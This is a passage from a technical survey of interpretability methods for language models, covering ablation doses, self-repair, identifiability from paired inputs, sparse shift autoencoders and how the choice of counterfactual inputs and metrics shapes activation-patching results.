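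When part of a network is ablated, other parts sometimes compensate, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, other heads partly compensated for the loss. The most systematic early study concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the repairing components were active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true, using pairs of statements that differ only in one attribute. If a component has the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they describe any replacement value $v$ by its dose,

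$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 swaps in the partner's value.

Suppose a component's value is 5 on the true statement, 3 on the false one and 4.5 on average over the dataset. Mean ablation then gives a dose of 0.5, which removes only half of the signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of −4, far beyond the −1 of a full swap. If the two values were 4.1 and 3.9 instead, mean ablation would give a dose of 5, making the signal five times as strong. So the dose varies from pair to pair without the experimenter choosing it.

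In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units supported the right answer. If a unit were a backup that switches on in an emergency, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of the units, it followed a sloping line instead:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

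Of these, 52 had a negative slope $\gamma$, so they counteracted the main neurons in normal runs. For example, a unit with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -2$ contributes −1.5 normally and 0.5 at a dose of 0. This increase looks like compensation, although the unit's mechanism hasn't changed.

Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes. This is strong evidence that much apparent repair comes from the ablation removing opposition that was already present. But the evidence comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the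 law no longer holds.

Later components also respond differently depending on how much of the network the edit reaches. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares completely removing a set of heads with cutting only their direct input to selected later heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full removal but hardly changed after the cut, so losing the direct input alone doesn't explain their response.

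Self-repair can also hide the backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well different rankings pick out the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each one after the main heads had been removed scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacement rules tested. At least for this purpose, which heads were ablated together mattered more than the replacement value.

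### Correspondences and mismatches

The table compares the edits with the interventions in the proofs, assuming linear mixing. All the edits differ from those interventions in that other variables already computed in the edited layer do not respond.

| Edit | On the activation | On the latents | Closest intervention in the proofs | Main mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or optimal ablation | Hard, fixed value | Fixes one combination of latents and can change each of them by an amount that depends on the input | Do-intervention, if the activation is itself a latent | No density; usually several targets; new dependencies between latents |
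| Resample ablation | Hard, random value | Redraws one combination of latents | Perfect intervention, if the activation is itself a latent | The activation's own distribution stays the same; usually several targets |
| Adding a vector | Shift | Constant shift, usually of several latents | Shift intervention | Covariances stay the same; with shifts alone, the causal graph may remain undetermined |
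| Adding noise | Random shift | Random shifts of several latents that rise and fall together | Change in a variable's noise | Noise terms of different latents become correlated |
| Scaling | Soft | Replaces latents with new mixtures of the old ones | Soft intervention, if the activation is itself a latent with parents | Usually several targets; new dependencies between latents |

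## Whether pairs of inputs work as paired data

The theorems described so far compare whole datasets, because no observation in one has a counterpart in another. Interpretability researchers nearly always have paired observations. The Mary and John sentence is paired with a version in which Mary is the giver, and every patched run is paired with the same run unpatched. Other identifiability theorems apply to paired observations, and they require less in other respects.

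### What a pair adds

Take two independent latents, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate them into the measurements

$$x_1 = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Now suppose someone replaces $s_1$ with a fresh random value from the same distribution. The measurements form the same round cloud before and after. An analyst who receives the two datasets unpaired can't even tell that anything happened, which is the problem that resample ablation had. With pairs, the analyst can subtract:

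$$\tilde x - x = \frac{\tilde s_1 - s_1}{\sqrt 2}\,(1, 1).$$

Pairs in which only $s_1$ changes give differences along $(1, 1)$, and pairs in which only $s_2$ changes give differences along $(-1, 1)$. Plotted together, the differences form a cross whose arms are the two directions that ordinary samples could not reveal.

Separate samples of $x$ and $\tilde x$ give the distribution of each, but pairs also give their joint distribution, and so show what stayed the same within each pair. Pairing adds no information if the two members are drawn independently, because the joint distribution is then the product of the separate ones.

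### The argument from unchanged blocks

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that the idea also works when the mixing function is nonlinear. They assume independent, continuous latents and a smooth mixing function with a smooth inverse. The first input in each pair is generated by drawing all $d$ latents, and the second by keeping a random set $S$ of them and redrawing the other $k$. The analyst knows $k$ but not which latents changed. With unlimited data, any model of this form that fits the pairs recovers all the latents, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one.

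The core of the proof is short. Write a rival model's coordinate as a function of the true latents, $\hat z_j = \varphi_j(z)$, and suppose it never changes in pairs that share $z_S$:

$$\varphi_j(z_S, z_{\bar S}) = \varphi_j(z_S, \tilde z_{\bar S}).$$

The latents outside $S$ take fresh values each time, so $\varphi_j$ can't depend on them. This isolates a block of latents, and overlapping blocks isolate single latents. For example, pictures might show objects that vary in size, shape and colour. A coordinate that stays constant whenever size and shape do, and also whenever shape and colour do, can depend only on shape.

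Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, state this as a general rule for intersecting blocks. In their setting, the analyst knows which latents each pair shares, and the latents may be discrete. They also distinguish a coordinate that is consistent with size, meaning that holding it fixed holds size fixed, from one that is restricted to size, meaning that changing it changes nothing else. Neither property implies the other. For example, the coordinates $\hat z_1 = \text{size}$ and $\hat z_2 = \text{size} + \text{shape}$ fit pairs that always share size, but changing $\hat z_1$ while holding $\hat z_2$ fixed also changes the shape. Someone who patched $\hat z_1$ would transfer the right size but unknowingly change the shape.

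The argument separates all the latents only if, for every choice of two latents $i$ and $j$, some pairs change $j$ but not $i$. Locatello and colleagues require slightly more, that for each $i$ there are two kinds of pairs whose shared sets overlap only in $i$.

Their independence assumption is a serious restriction, since a network's variables often depend on one another. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, do without it. They divide the latents into content, which both members of a pair always share, and style, which may change and may depend on content. They assume smooth, invertible mixing, a latent density that is positive almost everywhere, and some chance for each style variable to move to any nearby value. An encoder $g$ then recovers the content if it minimises

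$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)).$$

The first term rewards the encoder for giving both members of a pair the same code. A constant code would satisfy this term, so the entropy term $H$ rewards codes that vary across pairs. The learned code contains all the content and none of the style, but it may mix the content variables through any invertible function.

### Before and after an intervention

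When latents cause one another, an intervention on one can change several. Suppose $V_2 = V_1 + \varepsilon$ and an intervention gives $V_1$ a new value. Both latents change, but $V_2 - V_1$ does not, because the noise term $\varepsilon$ keeps its value. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) bases its theorem on pairs of this kind, which show the system before and after a perfect intervention on one random latent, or on none. The analyst doesn't know which, and all the other noise terms stay the same.

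Pairs of observations from before and after an intervention determine the causal graph and the latents, up to the order of the latents and a separate rescaling of each, under several assumptions. The latents must be real-valued, the mixing smooth and invertible, and each mechanism invertible in its noise. Every independence in the distribution must follow from the causal graph, and every latent must sometimes be the target of the intervention. With unpaired data, general mixing and more than two latents, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues needed two perfect interventions on each latent. With pairs, one is enough, and the analyst needs no labels showing which observations came from which intervention.

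With $n$ latents, a pair consists of $2n$ latent values, but pairs from an intervention on $V_i$ fill only $n + 1$ dimensions, one for each old value and one for the new value of $V_i$. Pairs from interventions on different latents lie on different surfaces, so the analyst can sort them by target. A perfect intervention also makes the new value of $V_i$ independent of the old state, and the new value of the rival model's target must be independent of the old state too. On the real line, only two smooth maps turn one given distribution into another, one increasing and one decreasing, so the map from $V_i$ to the rival's coordinate can't vary with the old state. That coordinate must therefore be a function of $V_i$ alone.

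Brehmer and colleagues also give two cases where this fails. In the first, interventions are imperfect, and the pairs can fail to distinguish $V_2$ from $V_1 + V_2$, just as unpaired data can. In the second, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are angles, $V_1$ causes $V_2$, and each intervention sets its target to a uniformly random angle. Subtracting $V_1$ from a uniform angle leaves it uniform, so a model with $V_2 - V_1$ in place of $V_2$, and no causal arrow, also fits the pairs perfectly. Such cases may arise in practice, since language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle.

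### Two pairings in one experiment

An interchange intervention involves two pairs of runs. One pair is the unpatched runs on the base and source inputs, and the other is the base run with and without the patch.

| | Base run and source run | Base run with and without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher knows | Both texts, and which concepts the edit was meant to change | Which part of the activations changed, and its new value |
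| What the runs share | Whatever the two texts leave the same inside the network | The input, the earlier activations and the rest of the edited layer |
| Which theorem could apply | Locatello and colleagues for independent concepts; von Kügelgen and colleagues for a block that never changes; Brehmer and colleagues if the edit acts as a perfect intervention on one latent | Locatello and colleagues if each patch changes whole latents; Brehmer and colleagues at a later layer, if it replaces exactly one |

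Whether a base and source work as paired data depends on how the researcher chooses the source. In the three-digit example, all million combinations of base and source count equally, so the two inputs are independent. This is fine for testing a hypothesis about the sum, but the pairs give no more information than separate samples of bases and sources would.

Carefully edited sentences work better as paired data, but the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues recovers the part that most patching experiments try to hold constant. If every source differs from its base in who gives the drink, the giver counts as style, and the theorem isolates the rest of the sentence. To isolate a signal for the giver's position, one would pair sentences that share this position and differ in everything else.

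The patched and unpatched runs share exactly the same noise. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Triplet* that pairs with identical noise are perfect counterfactuals, which are rarely available in the physical world. Between two photographs of a kitchen, for example, the camera has moved and other things have changed.

However, the patched and unpatched runs share a set of activations, which may not be the latents. In the rotated example from earlier, patching $a_1$ leaves $a_2$ unchanged but changes both latents, $c_1$ and $c_2$. If we collected many such pairs, patching $a_1$ in some and $a_2$ in others, and used the argument from unchanged blocks, we would recover $a_1$ and $a_2$, which we already knew we had changed one at a time. Patching along $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ changes $c_1$ alone, but we would need to have already found $c_1$ to choose that direction.

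We could learn more from a later layer. Suppose the patch replaces exactly $V_1$ with its value from a random source input, and the network computes $V_2$ from $V_1$ and something else in the input. The later activations with and without the patch then resemble one of Brehmer and colleagues' pairs, since $V_2$ responds to the change in $V_1$ while its other influences stay fixed. The theorem applies only if those other influences vary independently of $V_1$ across inputs, no second copy of $V_1$ bypasses the patch, and the later layer still encodes both variables. These requirements are strong, but an experimenter could test the first two.

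### When an edited text is a poor counterpart

An edit to a text may change more than the researcher intended. In GPT-2 small, making Mary the giver changes both the token signal and the position signal. Such a pair can still be usable, because Locatello and colleagues allow several unknown changes per pair, but wrongly assuming a single change can cause problems. In their experiments with pairs of images, an older method that was given one changed factor per pair separated the factors less well when others had changed too. Their own method, which estimates what changed in each pair, adapted to different numbers of changes, though it worked best when few factors changed.

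Researchers also can't easily tell what an edit leaves unchanged. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with computer-generated pictures of objects such as a teapot, a hare and a dragon. In one experiment they made pairs by changing the hues in the scene and rendering it again. In another they distorted the colours of the finished picture. Neither procedure was supposed to affect the object or the spotlight's position. A simple classifier could identify the object from the learned code 100% of the time after the scene changes, but only 42% of the time after the colour distortion. The share of variance in the spotlight's position that the code explained fell from 0.91 to 0.17. Rewording a sentence is more like distorting a finished picture, because the researcher changes the words and can only hope that the network's other latents stay the same.

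Pairs also can't separate concepts that always change together, like sentiment and topic in the earlier example, however many pairs there are.

Finally, the theorems assume that the measurements determine all the latents. Brehmer and colleagues note that their method can't detect a causal variable that doesn't affect the data, and a layer may not yet have computed the variable we want. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer almost never gives two texts the same activations, so the activations determine the text and every concept in it. But most of the theorems for pairs also need continuous latents and a smooth inverse, and the variable for who gives the drink is discrete, since its value is one of two names.

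### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) apply the theory of pairs directly to language models in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Their autoencoder describes the difference between two activation vectors as a few changes in concepts, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder describes single vectors.

They assume that activations encode concepts linearly, $z = Ac$. Subtracting the members of a pair gives

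$$\tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c) = A_V\,\delta_V,$$

where $V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, $\delta_V$ holds their changes and $A_V$ contains the matching columns of $A$. Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out. The activations therefore don't have to determine every concept in the text, of which there may be far more than there are activations. They only have to determine the changes in $V$. The cancellation depends on linearity. If an activation held the product $c_1c_2$, its response to a change in $c_1$ would depend on the unchanged $c_2$.

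The method learns an encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$, both linear apart from a constant, by solving

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(\delta^z)\rVert_0 \leq \beta,$$

where $\delta^z = \tilde z - z$ and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero. Suppose there are as many learned coordinates as concepts in $V$, and $\beta$ is the true average number of changes per pair. The changes must span all the directions in $V$, and for any two concepts, some pairs must change each without the other. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Under these conditions, Joshi and colleagues prove that each learned coordinate is the change in one concept, up to order and scale.

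The proof first uses perfect reconstruction to narrow the answer to an unknown invertible mixture of the concepts. It then uses sparsity to rule out mixing. A coordinate such as $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ is nonzero whenever either concept changes, so any genuine mixing raises the average number of nonzero coordinates above $\beta$.

The requirement that the sizes vary continuously is easy to overlook, and yes-or-no concepts violate it. Suppose equal numbers of pairs change gender, language or both, always by exactly 1. A rival model can use one coordinate for "gender and language together" and another for language:

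| What changed | True coordinates (gender, language) | Rival coordinates (both together, language) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Language | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Each description uses four nonzero entries for the three kinds of pairs, so we can't choose between them by counting entries. One of Joshi and colleagues' datasets has this design. In practice they limit the total size of the changes instead of their number, which can break such a tie, but their theorem doesn't cover that version.

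They trained the method on last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. Four small datasets, with around 100 to 200 pairs each, consisted of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" or an English noun and its translation. Four larger ones came from existing collections of truthful answers, flattery, refusals and short biographies. To score a method, they matched each known concept with a learned coordinate and averaged the correlations, so that 1 means perfect recovery. With Gemma, the scores were:

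| What varies | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
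| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The French and German dataset gives the most impressive result. The two concepts are correlated, but each pair changes only one of them, so the tie described above can't arise. The first two datasets are weaker tests of identifiability because only one concept varies in each, so it has nothing to mix with. The probe did better on the four larger datasets, as one might expect, since it sees the labels.

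The advantage mostly disappeared with Pythia. The new method scored 0.71 on French and German, compared with 0.70 for an existing sparse autoencoder, and it did worse on sycophancy (0.43 versus 0.49).

Recovery also depends on the number of learned coordinates. In a separate test, recovery was about 0.99 on the small datasets when this number matched the number of varying concepts, but between 0.70 and 0.76 when it was larger. Steering became more accurate with the extra coordinates, so a higher recovery score doesn't always mean better steering. Joshi and colleagues measured steering accuracy by how closely an edited activation pointed in the same direction as the real activation for the changed text.

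They suggest that in practice one could pair texts at random. Independent draws contain no more information than separate samples, so any benefit from pairing them would have to come from the sparsity assumption. That assumption requires concepts to often take exactly the same value in two unrelated texts, which is plausible for a rare topic that neither text mentions, but not for something like tone, which varies by degrees.

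### A recovered concept may go unused

Even perfect recovery of a concept would not show that the network uses it. The sparse shift autoencoder learns only from activations at one layer, so deleting everything after that layer would not change the directions it learns. Probes have the same weakness, as Geiger and colleagues' early study of BERT showed.

Joshi and colleagues ran one experiment on the network's behaviour. Of the directions learned from the biographies, they took the one that correlated best with gender labels and added it to Gemma's last layer while the model continued prompts about male-dominated professions, such as an announcement by a technology company's CEO. This direction switched the continuations to female pronouns at a lower strength than a direction from an existing sparse autoencoder did. The output therefore responds to the direction, but the network does little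 after the last layer except choose the next word, so a direction that merely made "she" and "her" more likely would have the same effect.

Swapping activations can supply the missing evidence. Let $r_k$ be the linear part of the encoder for concept $k$ and $q_k$ the matching column of the decoder. A researcher could freeze both and patch with

$$h' = h_b + q_k\, r_k(h_s - h_b).$$

If the theorem's assumptions hold and the base and source differ only in concepts from $V$, this edit gives concept $k$ its source value and leaves the other concepts unchanged. The directions would come from differences between natural activations, and not, as in distributed alignment search, from a search for swaps that match a high-level model's predictions. If the swaps then changed the output as the high-level model predicts, such a search could not explain the match.

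## How the choice of counterfactual input changes the result

A swap can show that a network uses a variable only if the base and source inputs differ in that variable. If an activation has the same value on both inputs, overwriting it changes nothing, even if the answer depends heavily on it. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that process the leader's identity, but not components that make the network answer with a country, because both prompts should be completed with a country.

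The source determines what a patch can reveal. If the base is "The Colosseum is in", patching from a sentence about the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the base shows where it handles the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies this to multiple-choice questions by changing either the symbol of the right answer or its content.

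### Different alterations of one sentence

In indirect object identification, researchers can alter "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in many ways. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda:

| Names in the altered sentence | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John ... Mary | The recipient's name and its position | The names in the opening clause |
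| John, Mary ... Mary | The recipient's name | The recipient's position |
| Alice, Bob ... Bob | Both names | The recipient's position and the repetition |
| Mary, John ... Alice | Whether any name is repeated | The names in the opening clause |
| Alice, Bob ... Carol | All the names and the repetition | The rest of the sentence |

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the alteration matters in GPT-2 small. They ran the network on altered sentences, restored one attention head's output at a time from the original sentence, and measured the logit difference. A head counted as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many of the three Name Mover Heads and four S-Inhibition Heads passed this test:

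| Alteration | Name Mover Heads | S-Inhibition Heads |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's name replaces the giver's second mention | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Noise added to the giver's second mention | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Random new names in the opening clause | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

The same S-Inhibition Head can seem important or unimportant depending on the altered sentence. This is probably because S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers, which copy names from the sentence. If the altered sentence no longer contains "Mary", restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs can't make the Name Movers copy that name, but restoring a Name Mover's output supplies it directly. If both names are still there, restoring an S-Inhibition Head can redirect several Name Movers at once.

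The noise experiment also found a head that detects repeated names. The name replacement missed this head, probably because a name still occurs twice after the replacement, whereas noise hides the repetition.

### Noise or different words

Zhang and Nanda corrupt a word with noise by adding large random numbers to its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. This method doesn't require a second sentence of the same length and structure. But such inputs never occur in training, and the noise may disrupt more than the information it is meant to remove.

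Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Mover Heads' attention depends on how the input is corrupted. On ordinary sentences, these heads give the recipient's name 0.58 of their attention on average. Replacing the giver's second mention with the recipient's name swaps the two names' roles but preserves this pattern. After noise is added instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered only 49% of the logit difference after noise, compared with 104% after the name replacement.

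The choice also affected a well-known result about factual recall. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that language models retrieve facts mainly at the last word of the subject, in the middle MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about Kinkakuji Temple. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable when they swapped in a different subject instead. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a different subject.

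Whether noise makes effects look more concentrated depends on the task. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, but they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

Part of the factual-recall peak also came from patching five neighbouring layers together. In tests with noise, joint patches of three, five or ten layers produced peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Single-layer patches showed only a weak peak. A joint effect like this comes from the group of layers and can't be attributed to the middle layer.

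Researchers still use noise, but some now check it against other corruptions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that noise produced repeated characters, code fragments or other degenerate text in six of ten test cases. This can exaggerate how much a patch restores. Suppose the clean run scores 4, the patched run scores 2 and the corrupted run scores 0. The patch has restored 50% of the difference. If the noise lowers the corrupted score to −4 and the patched run still scores 2, the same patch seems to restore 75%. The paper's structural findings all held when the researchers repeated their main measurements with neutral words instead of noise.

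### The output measure

Results can depend on how researchers measure the output, even with the same inputs and the same patch. In the factual-recall experiment with noise, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens. The last token had a larger effect on the probability of the right answer (1.74 times as much) but a smaller effect on the logit difference (0.77 times as much). When they replaced the subject instead of adding noise, the last token had the larger effect on both measures, by factors of 4.33 and 1.22.

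Using probability as the metric can also make it harder to detect components that work against the right answer. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the giver's name, the probability of the right answer was only 0.03. Restoring a head that works against that answer could therefore lower its probability by at most 0.03, barely enough to pass their test. They missed one of the two heads known to have this effect, although they found both using the logit difference.

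The logit difference has a different weakness. It has about the same size but opposite signs on the original sentence and its mirror image. A patch that damaged the network until it could no longer distinguish the names would bring the difference to 0, which looks like 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately. They also recommend computing several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

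### Restoring and removing clean activations

Researchers must also choose which of the two runs to edit. Denoising restores clean activations in a corrupted run, and noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Researchers use these terms even if nobody has added any noise. The two directions can give different results, as the table shows for Heimersheim and Nanda's example of a component C that depends on A and B.

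| A | B | C = A and B | C = A or B | C = A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (1) | Clean (1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean (1) | Corrupted (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted (0) | Clean (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted (0) | Corrupted (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting B in a clean run (noising) and restoring A in a corrupted run (denoising) both leave A clean and B corrupted. Noising compares the resulting output with that of the clean run in the top row, while denoising compares it with that of the corrupted run in the bottom row. In the "and" column, the output differs only from the top row, so only noising reveals that A and B matter. In the "or" column, it differs only from the bottom row, so only denoising reveals this.

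Whether patching detects a component can also depend on the component's position in the network. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising either the head or the neuron stops the network from predicting "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the prediction, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising the head alone doesn't, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". A researcher who only denoised could therefore miss the head.

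Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the last column of the table, in which A and B make separate contributions that both noising and denoising detect. They search for circuits with each method and classify connections by which search finds them. A connection found only by noising belongs to an "and", one found only by denoising belongs to an "or", and one found by both belongs to a sum.

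Chen and colleagues tested this classification on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections to the same component. For an "and", removing two did about as much harm as removing one. For an "or", removing one did little harm. For a sum, removing two did much more harm than removing one. The results for pairs are better evidence for the classification, because the results for single connections largely follow from how the connections had been sorted.

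Using both directions also made the search more stable. With one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections, circuits from different random seeds differed by about 90 more connections when Chen and colleagues used noising alone than when they used both directions. If either of two connections is enough, a search that uses only noising may keep whichever one it doesn't remove first. The combined circuits reproduced the network's behaviour about as well as those from noising alone, but removing them from the network did more damage. The classification assumes that the two searches return circuits of similar size, and it will mislabel some sums as "and" or "or" if one search returns many more connections.

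*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, still describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. It takes its input pairs from the preferred and rejected answers in existing datasets. This saves work, but the two answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that patching can transfer correlated variables together, and recommends pairs with controlled differences.

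### One pair that separates two models

In the three-digit example, the result of one swap was consistent with both $x + y$ and $y + z$, and a swap from a different source distinguished them. A whole set of pairs can also fail to distinguish two high-level models if both predict the same output for every swap in the set. Any network will then get the same score under both models. Researchers can check whether the predictions differ before running the network, because they depend only on the high-level models and the chosen pairs.

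A task from Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, provides a small example. The network must answer "true" if $p$ and $q$ are both true, or if $r$ is true:

$$y = (p \land q) \lor r.$$

Suppose we want to know what a location $L$ encodes. According to the first model, $L$ holds the finished answer $y$. According to the second, $L$ holds only $r$, and the network combines it with $p$ and $q$ later. For a base $b$ and a source $s$, the models predict

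$$\hat y_1 = (p_s \land q_s) \lor r_s, \qquad \hat y_2 = (p_b \land q_b) \lor r_s.$$

Now suppose we test only inputs in which $p$ and $q$ are not both true. There are six such inputs, which give 36 ordered pairs of base and source. Both predictions reduce to $r_s$ on every pair, so if $L$ holds $r$, both models score 100%.

To separate them, we can add a pair whose base has $p$ and $q$ both true:

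| Base $(p, q, r)$ | Source $(p, q, r)$ | Prediction if $L$ holds the answer | Prediction if $L$ holds $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | True | True |
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | False | False |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | False | True |

The network outputs "true" on the last pair, which refutes the first model. With all eight inputs, the models disagree on 12 of the 64 ordered pairs, and the first model scores 81%.

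Li and colleagues got nearly this result in a real network. They trained GPT-2 small on the task until it was 99.7% accurate, then used distributed alignment search to look for the finished answer. At one location in layer 7, interchange intervention accuracy was about 78%. They later found $r$ at the same location.

The added pair distinguishes only these two models. A third model might agree with the second on all 64 pairs, and a researcher would have to think of that model before designing a pair to test it.

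### Sorting inputs by where a model holds

An accuracy of 78% could mean that the hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or that it holds for some inputs and fails for others. Li and colleagues developed a way to distinguish these cases:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and choose a high-level model and an alignment.
2. Link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions.
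3. Look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

The third step relaxes the approach in Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study, which looked for groups in which every swap worked. In the logic task, the method found two groups, one where $p$ and $q$ were both true and one where they were not. This suggested that the high-level model needed a separate variable for $p \land q$. Repeating the procedure on that variable separated $p$ from $q$. Li and colleagues concluded that the network computes $(p \land q) \lor r$ rather than the equivalent $(p \lor r) \land (q \lor r)$.

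High accuracy within a group isn't always informative. In the group where $p$ and $q$ are both true, every correct answer is "true", so a swap that did nothing would also match the prediction. Failed swaps between groups are more informative because they show which distinction the original model leaves out.

Li and colleagues also studied how Gemma-2-2B-Instruct retrieves information from a list of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". Their high-level model has a variable for the position of the statement that the question asks about. Only 24% of the input pairs were linked. The high-level model worked well for the first three positions and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. When a classifier selected new inputs using only the position, 90% of swaps succeeded. When a classifier used sparse autoencoder features instead, 98% succeeded, so position doesn't fully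 explain where the high-level model works.

In a third test, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that encodes the language spoken in a city, separately from its country and other attributes. The best alignment scored only 14.3% on held-out data. They sorted the inputs and found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so these scores give little evidence for a language variable. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the subspace does not encode language in general.

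### Different models for different inputs

The logic network seems to do the same thing on every input, and the first high-level model was only missing a variable. But a network might be at different stages of a computation on different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes this possibility with high-level models that use different variables depending on the input.

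Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each of the three numbers separately through layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, they found partial evidence for several variables. Of the three possible partial sums, the sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can't use the third number when it processes the second.

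Pîslar and colleagues then assigned each input to one of several high-level models, such as one that stores $z$ and another that stores $y + z$. They assigned inputs that fit none of these to a trivial model whose only variable is the total. The trivial model always scores 100% because it leaves out the intermediate steps. For each combination, they therefore report both the accuracy of its swaps and the share of inputs it assigns to a nontrivial model.

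When the required accuracy was 90% or higher, combinations of models explained more inputs than single models did. Combining models also helped in a logic task with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, the single models covered at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues lowered the requirement to 80%, the single models covered every input too, so combining them made no difference.

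These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the algorithm chooses each group using the same swaps that determine its score. It also scores only swaps within a group, so predicting the result of a swap between two groups would require a further hypothesis. Unlike the classifiers of Li and colleagues, it doesn't provide a rule for assigning new inputs to groups.

### Statistical guarantees for a declared set of swaps

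Fixed pairs of inputs, like those in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, make scores comparable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a July 2026 paper by Amir Asiaee, goes further by treating each score as an estimate of an average over a stated population:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big].$$

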